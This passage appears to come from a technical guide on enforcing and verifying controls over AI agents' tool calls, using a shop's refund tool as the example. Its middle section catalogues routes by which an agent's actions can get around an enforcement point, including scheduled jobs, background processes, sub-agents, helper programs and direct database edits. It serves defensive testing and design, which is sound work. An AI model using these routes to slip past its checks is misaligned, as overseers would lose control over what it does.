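- **Rare arguments.** A refund tool may work for thousands of orders and fail on one with two currencies. Testers should therefore try every optional argument, the values on either side of each limit, and input that is empty or malformed.
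- **Later versions.** A result applies only to the version that someone tested, and a remote server can change without notice.

The shop can check a remote server by repeating a fixed set of harmless calls and comparing the answers with earlier ones. *ProbeID* (2026) tested this idea on a counter that adds 1 at each call and an impostor that adds 2. When all the calls shared one session, the real counter's total kept rising, so its answers no longer matched its earlier ones and the test was inconclusive. Starting a fresh server for each set of calls solved the problem. The shop can't restart the delivery company's server, so it would need a test system that the company resets.

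### Finding routes around the enforcement point

An accurate record doesn't help if a call can avoid the software that applies it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and shows which of them a check can cover from each of eight positions. Four of those positions are below.

| Position of the check | Routes it should always check, out of 15 |
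|---|---|
| A gateway for tool calls over HTTP | 1 |
| A gateway that all tool servers must use, with direct network access blocked | 3 |
| The harness's own permission system | 5 |
| The kernel | 13 |

Five routes bypass every position except the kernel: operations that a tool's code performs directly, helper programs on the same machine, scheduled jobs, background processes that keep running after a call ends, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness. Adding a gateway to the harness's permission system closes none of them.

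Toyoda and colleagues also tested real products with 15 scripted actions. They compared each product's log with an independent kernel record to see which actions had taken effect unchecked. With both a gateway and the harness's permission system in place, all seven tool calls went through a check, but the other eight actions took effect without one.

The kernel-level product did much worse than you would expect from its position. It checked 7 of the 15 actions and missed all 7 tool calls, because it didn't monitor the necessary operations. A builder should test the actual product instead of relying on a diagram. The tests covered only 4 of the 15 routes, so the results for the other 11 are predictions.

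People who build such systems can overlook routes too. *Governed MCP* (Son, 2026) describes an operating system with a built-in check on tool calls. An earlier version of the paper claimed that all 123 routes went through the check. Son later rebuilt the test, listed 59 routes and found six that reached protected resources without a check, so the new version withdraws the claim. *SaltBench* (2026) reports a similar oversight. Its sandbox stopped shell commands from reading certain files, but the harness's own file-reading tool ran outside the sandbox. The researchers discovered this only after collecting all their results.

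The shop can start its own list from the effect it wants to control. For refunds, the list might look like this:

| Route to a refund | Test | Passing result |
|---|---|---|
| `issue_refund` | Request a refund that the rules forbid | A refusal and a log entry |
| Code that contacts the payment company | Try it with every credential the agent can read | The connection or the credential fails |
| The payment company's website | Open it in the agent's browser | No employee's login is available |
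| A second MCP server with a refund tool | Connect it and call the tool | A refusal, because the tool is off |
| A sub-agent | Have it request a refund its parent may not make | A refusal and a log entry |
| A scheduled job | Schedule a refund for after the agent's run ends | No payment |
| The order database | Mark an order "refund due" and wait for the nightly payments | The database refuses the change |

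Staff should run these tests against the payment company's test system, using the agent's real credentials and network access. *ZeroGate* (2026) adds a final test, switching off the enforcement point and trying the refunds again. Any refund that still goes through didn't depend on the enforcement point. A trial in which the enforcement point only logs what it would have refused can reveal missing connections, but can't show that the enforcement point would have stopped anything.

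A broken test can look exactly like a successful one, because every attempted bypass will fail if the test system is down. Toyoda and colleagues therefore begin each run with an action that the product must refuse, and continue only if it refuses and logs the refusal. The shop also needs to confirm that a permitted refund succeeds and that its monitoring would detect an unauthorised one.

Khan compares three ways to close a route around the check, which differ in what happens when someone makes a mistake. Developers can wrap each tool in code that calls the check, but a tool that someone forgets to wrap will run unchecked. A program can scan the source code for unwrapped tools, but it can miss calls that the software assembles while running. The operating system can block outgoing connections that don't pass through the check, which works even for a forgotten tool but covers only effects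 that travel over the network.

Some routes may stay open because closing them would break something else. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) offers no guarantee for routes that avoid its check, and *Who Holds the Pen?* (2026) excludes routes where its audit finds a bypass. The shop can list its open routes in the registry and exclude them from its claims. If an employee's browser can still issue refunds, for example, the shop can't claim that every refund passes through the enforcement point.

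### Proving things about the rules

A test covers only the calls that someone tries, but a computer can often check access rules against every possible request. Cedar, an open-source language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) uses for such rules, makes this possible. *Cedar* (2024) presents proofs that the language's design refuses any request that no rule permits, and that a prohibition always overrides a permission.

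To compare two sets of rules, software translates both into formulas. A program called a solver then searches for a request that one set allows and the other refuses, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. If such a request exists, the solver returns it as a counterexample, and if none exists, the two sets allow exactly the same requests. Testing can compare the rules only on the requests in the test suite, as *AutoCedar* (2026) points out.

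AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* gives the example of a photo-sharing service whose users may view their own photos and any public image. A developer splits this rule into two permissions and a prohibition on viewing private photos. The analysis shows that the new version is stricter, even though it looks equivalent, because owners can no longer see their own private photos. The shop could use the same method to check whether its rules ever allow a refund above $50 without approval.

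*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves that if any of five such analyses finds no violation, none exists, and if it reports one, a real request could cause it. The analyses found possible mistakes in the rules of 3 of 8 example applications. Each query took less than 60 milliseconds in total, so the shop could check its rules after every edit.

These proofs depend on several assumptions:

- The solver, which is outside the proof, gives correct answers.
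- The schema, a list of the kinds of data the rules can use, matches the shop's real data.
- The production software behaves like the mathematical model. Cedar's developers check this with large numbers of random tests, but they don't prove it.
- The facts in each request are true. If the database links an order to the wrong customer, a correct rule will allow the wrong refund.

Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error, which can surprise people who write prohibitions. Suppose the shop forbids refunds to customers whose accounts have a fraud flag, but one customer's record has no field for the flag. The rule will fail because the field is missing, and another rule may then permit the refund. Checking the rules against the schema can catch this kind of error in advance, provided the data fits the schema.

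### Proving things about the harness

Eisenach and colleagues extend proof from the rules to the harness. Their system, L3M, rates each tool by its effect classes (the kinds of access that its code uses). L3M is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.

| What Eisenach and colleagues prove | What the result depends on |
|---|---|
| A tool always gets a review if its effects can't be undone and have no preset limit | The default review settings, and a correct rating for each effect class |
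| A new sub-agent never has more permission than its parent | The check that L3M makes when the sub-agent starts; a person can widen the permission later |
| L3M can restore the old contents of an edited file | Git returns the same data that L3M stored |
| A file tool can't name a path that climbs out of the agent's folders | A separate check, made while the tool runs, for links that lead elsewhere |

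The first result is narrower than it sounds. L3M can send code to an approved outside repository without a review because someone set that limit in advance, but nobody can recall the code afterwards. Approving a destination also doesn't make every disclosure to it acceptable.

Each theorem covers one check, and Eisenach and colleagues argue informally that the checks work together. They also assume that the code connecting L3M to the operating system is correct. If that code changed a file during an operation rated read-only, the tool's rating would be wrong even though every proof was still valid.

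Trying to prove a claim can reveal that it is false. Eisenach and colleagues wanted to show that no agent lower in the tree could exceed the permissions of the first agent. A counterexample confirmed in Lean showed that one could, because each sub-agent also receives access to its parent's own branches, so they had to prove a weaker claim. L3M won't build if a change breaks a theorem, but it may still build if a change rewrites the theorem. Someone other than the people and agents who edit the software should therefore control what the theorems state.

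Restricting L3M to tools that need no review also reduced what its agents could do. On 37 command-line tasks with three attempts each, agents running on Claude Opus 5 solved 27.0% with those tools and 41.7% when they also had a shell they could use without review. The shop could get much of the benefit with less work by proving properties of its access rules and testing its tools. Rewriting its tools in Lean would not prove anything about the payment company's software.

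### What 300 clean trials can prove

If staff run 300 test refunds and none goes wrong, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. As in the calculation for the trial pickups, the bound is the failure rate *p* at which (1 − *p*)^300 equals 5%, which is 0.99%. Dividing 3 by the number of clean trials gives a quick estimate.

| Trials without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
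|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Repeating the same $30 refund 300 times gives almost no evidence about refunds in another currency. If calls share a database, a fault in the first may cause the next 20 to fail or hide their failures. Staff can avoid both problems by choosing orders at random from past requests, with personal details replaced, and resetting the test system before each trial.

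Completing 300 trials without a failure doesn't limit how often an attacker could succeed. Suppose one order in 10,000 has an unusual format that gets past the ownership check. A random sample of 300 orders would miss it about 97% of the time, but an attacker who finds it can use it on every attempt. People hired to attack the system may find such a fault, but one may still exist if they don't. It is safer to have a solver check every request the rules could allow, and to remove credentials and connections that would let an agent bypass the rules.

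### An acceptance table

Before switching a tool on, the shop can require evidence for each of the five properties. If staff can't run a test, perhaps because the delivery company has no test system, they should record the result as "unknown" and keep the tool off until its owner accepts that risk in writing.

| Property | Evidence required | Result that fails it | Event that triggers a retest |
|---|---|---|---|
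| Scoped | A solver finds no forbidden request that the rules allow; calls just beyond each limit fail; every other listed route is closed | A call outside the limits takes effect by any route | A change to the rules, the schema, a credential or the agent's set of tools |
| Reversible | Staff run the tool on a disposable copy and then undo the effect, including after a colleague has made a later change | The undo leaves a difference that the record doesn't allow, or erases the colleague's work | A new tool version, a new program that reacts to the change, or a shorter backup period |
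| Auditable | The log matches an outside record, includes refused calls and exposes an entry that staff altered on purpose | An effect has no entry, or the alteration goes unnoticed | A new route to the effect, or a change to the log's format or storage |
| Pausable | Staff press stop during a refund, with an email queued and a sub-agent running, and count the effects at the receiving end | Anything takes effect that the shop had not already sent when staff pressed stop | A framework update, a new kind of sub-agent or a new outside company |
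| Off by default | Staff add a harmless new tool and change an approved one, then try to call both | Either call runs before a review | An update to the host or registry, or a new way to add tools |
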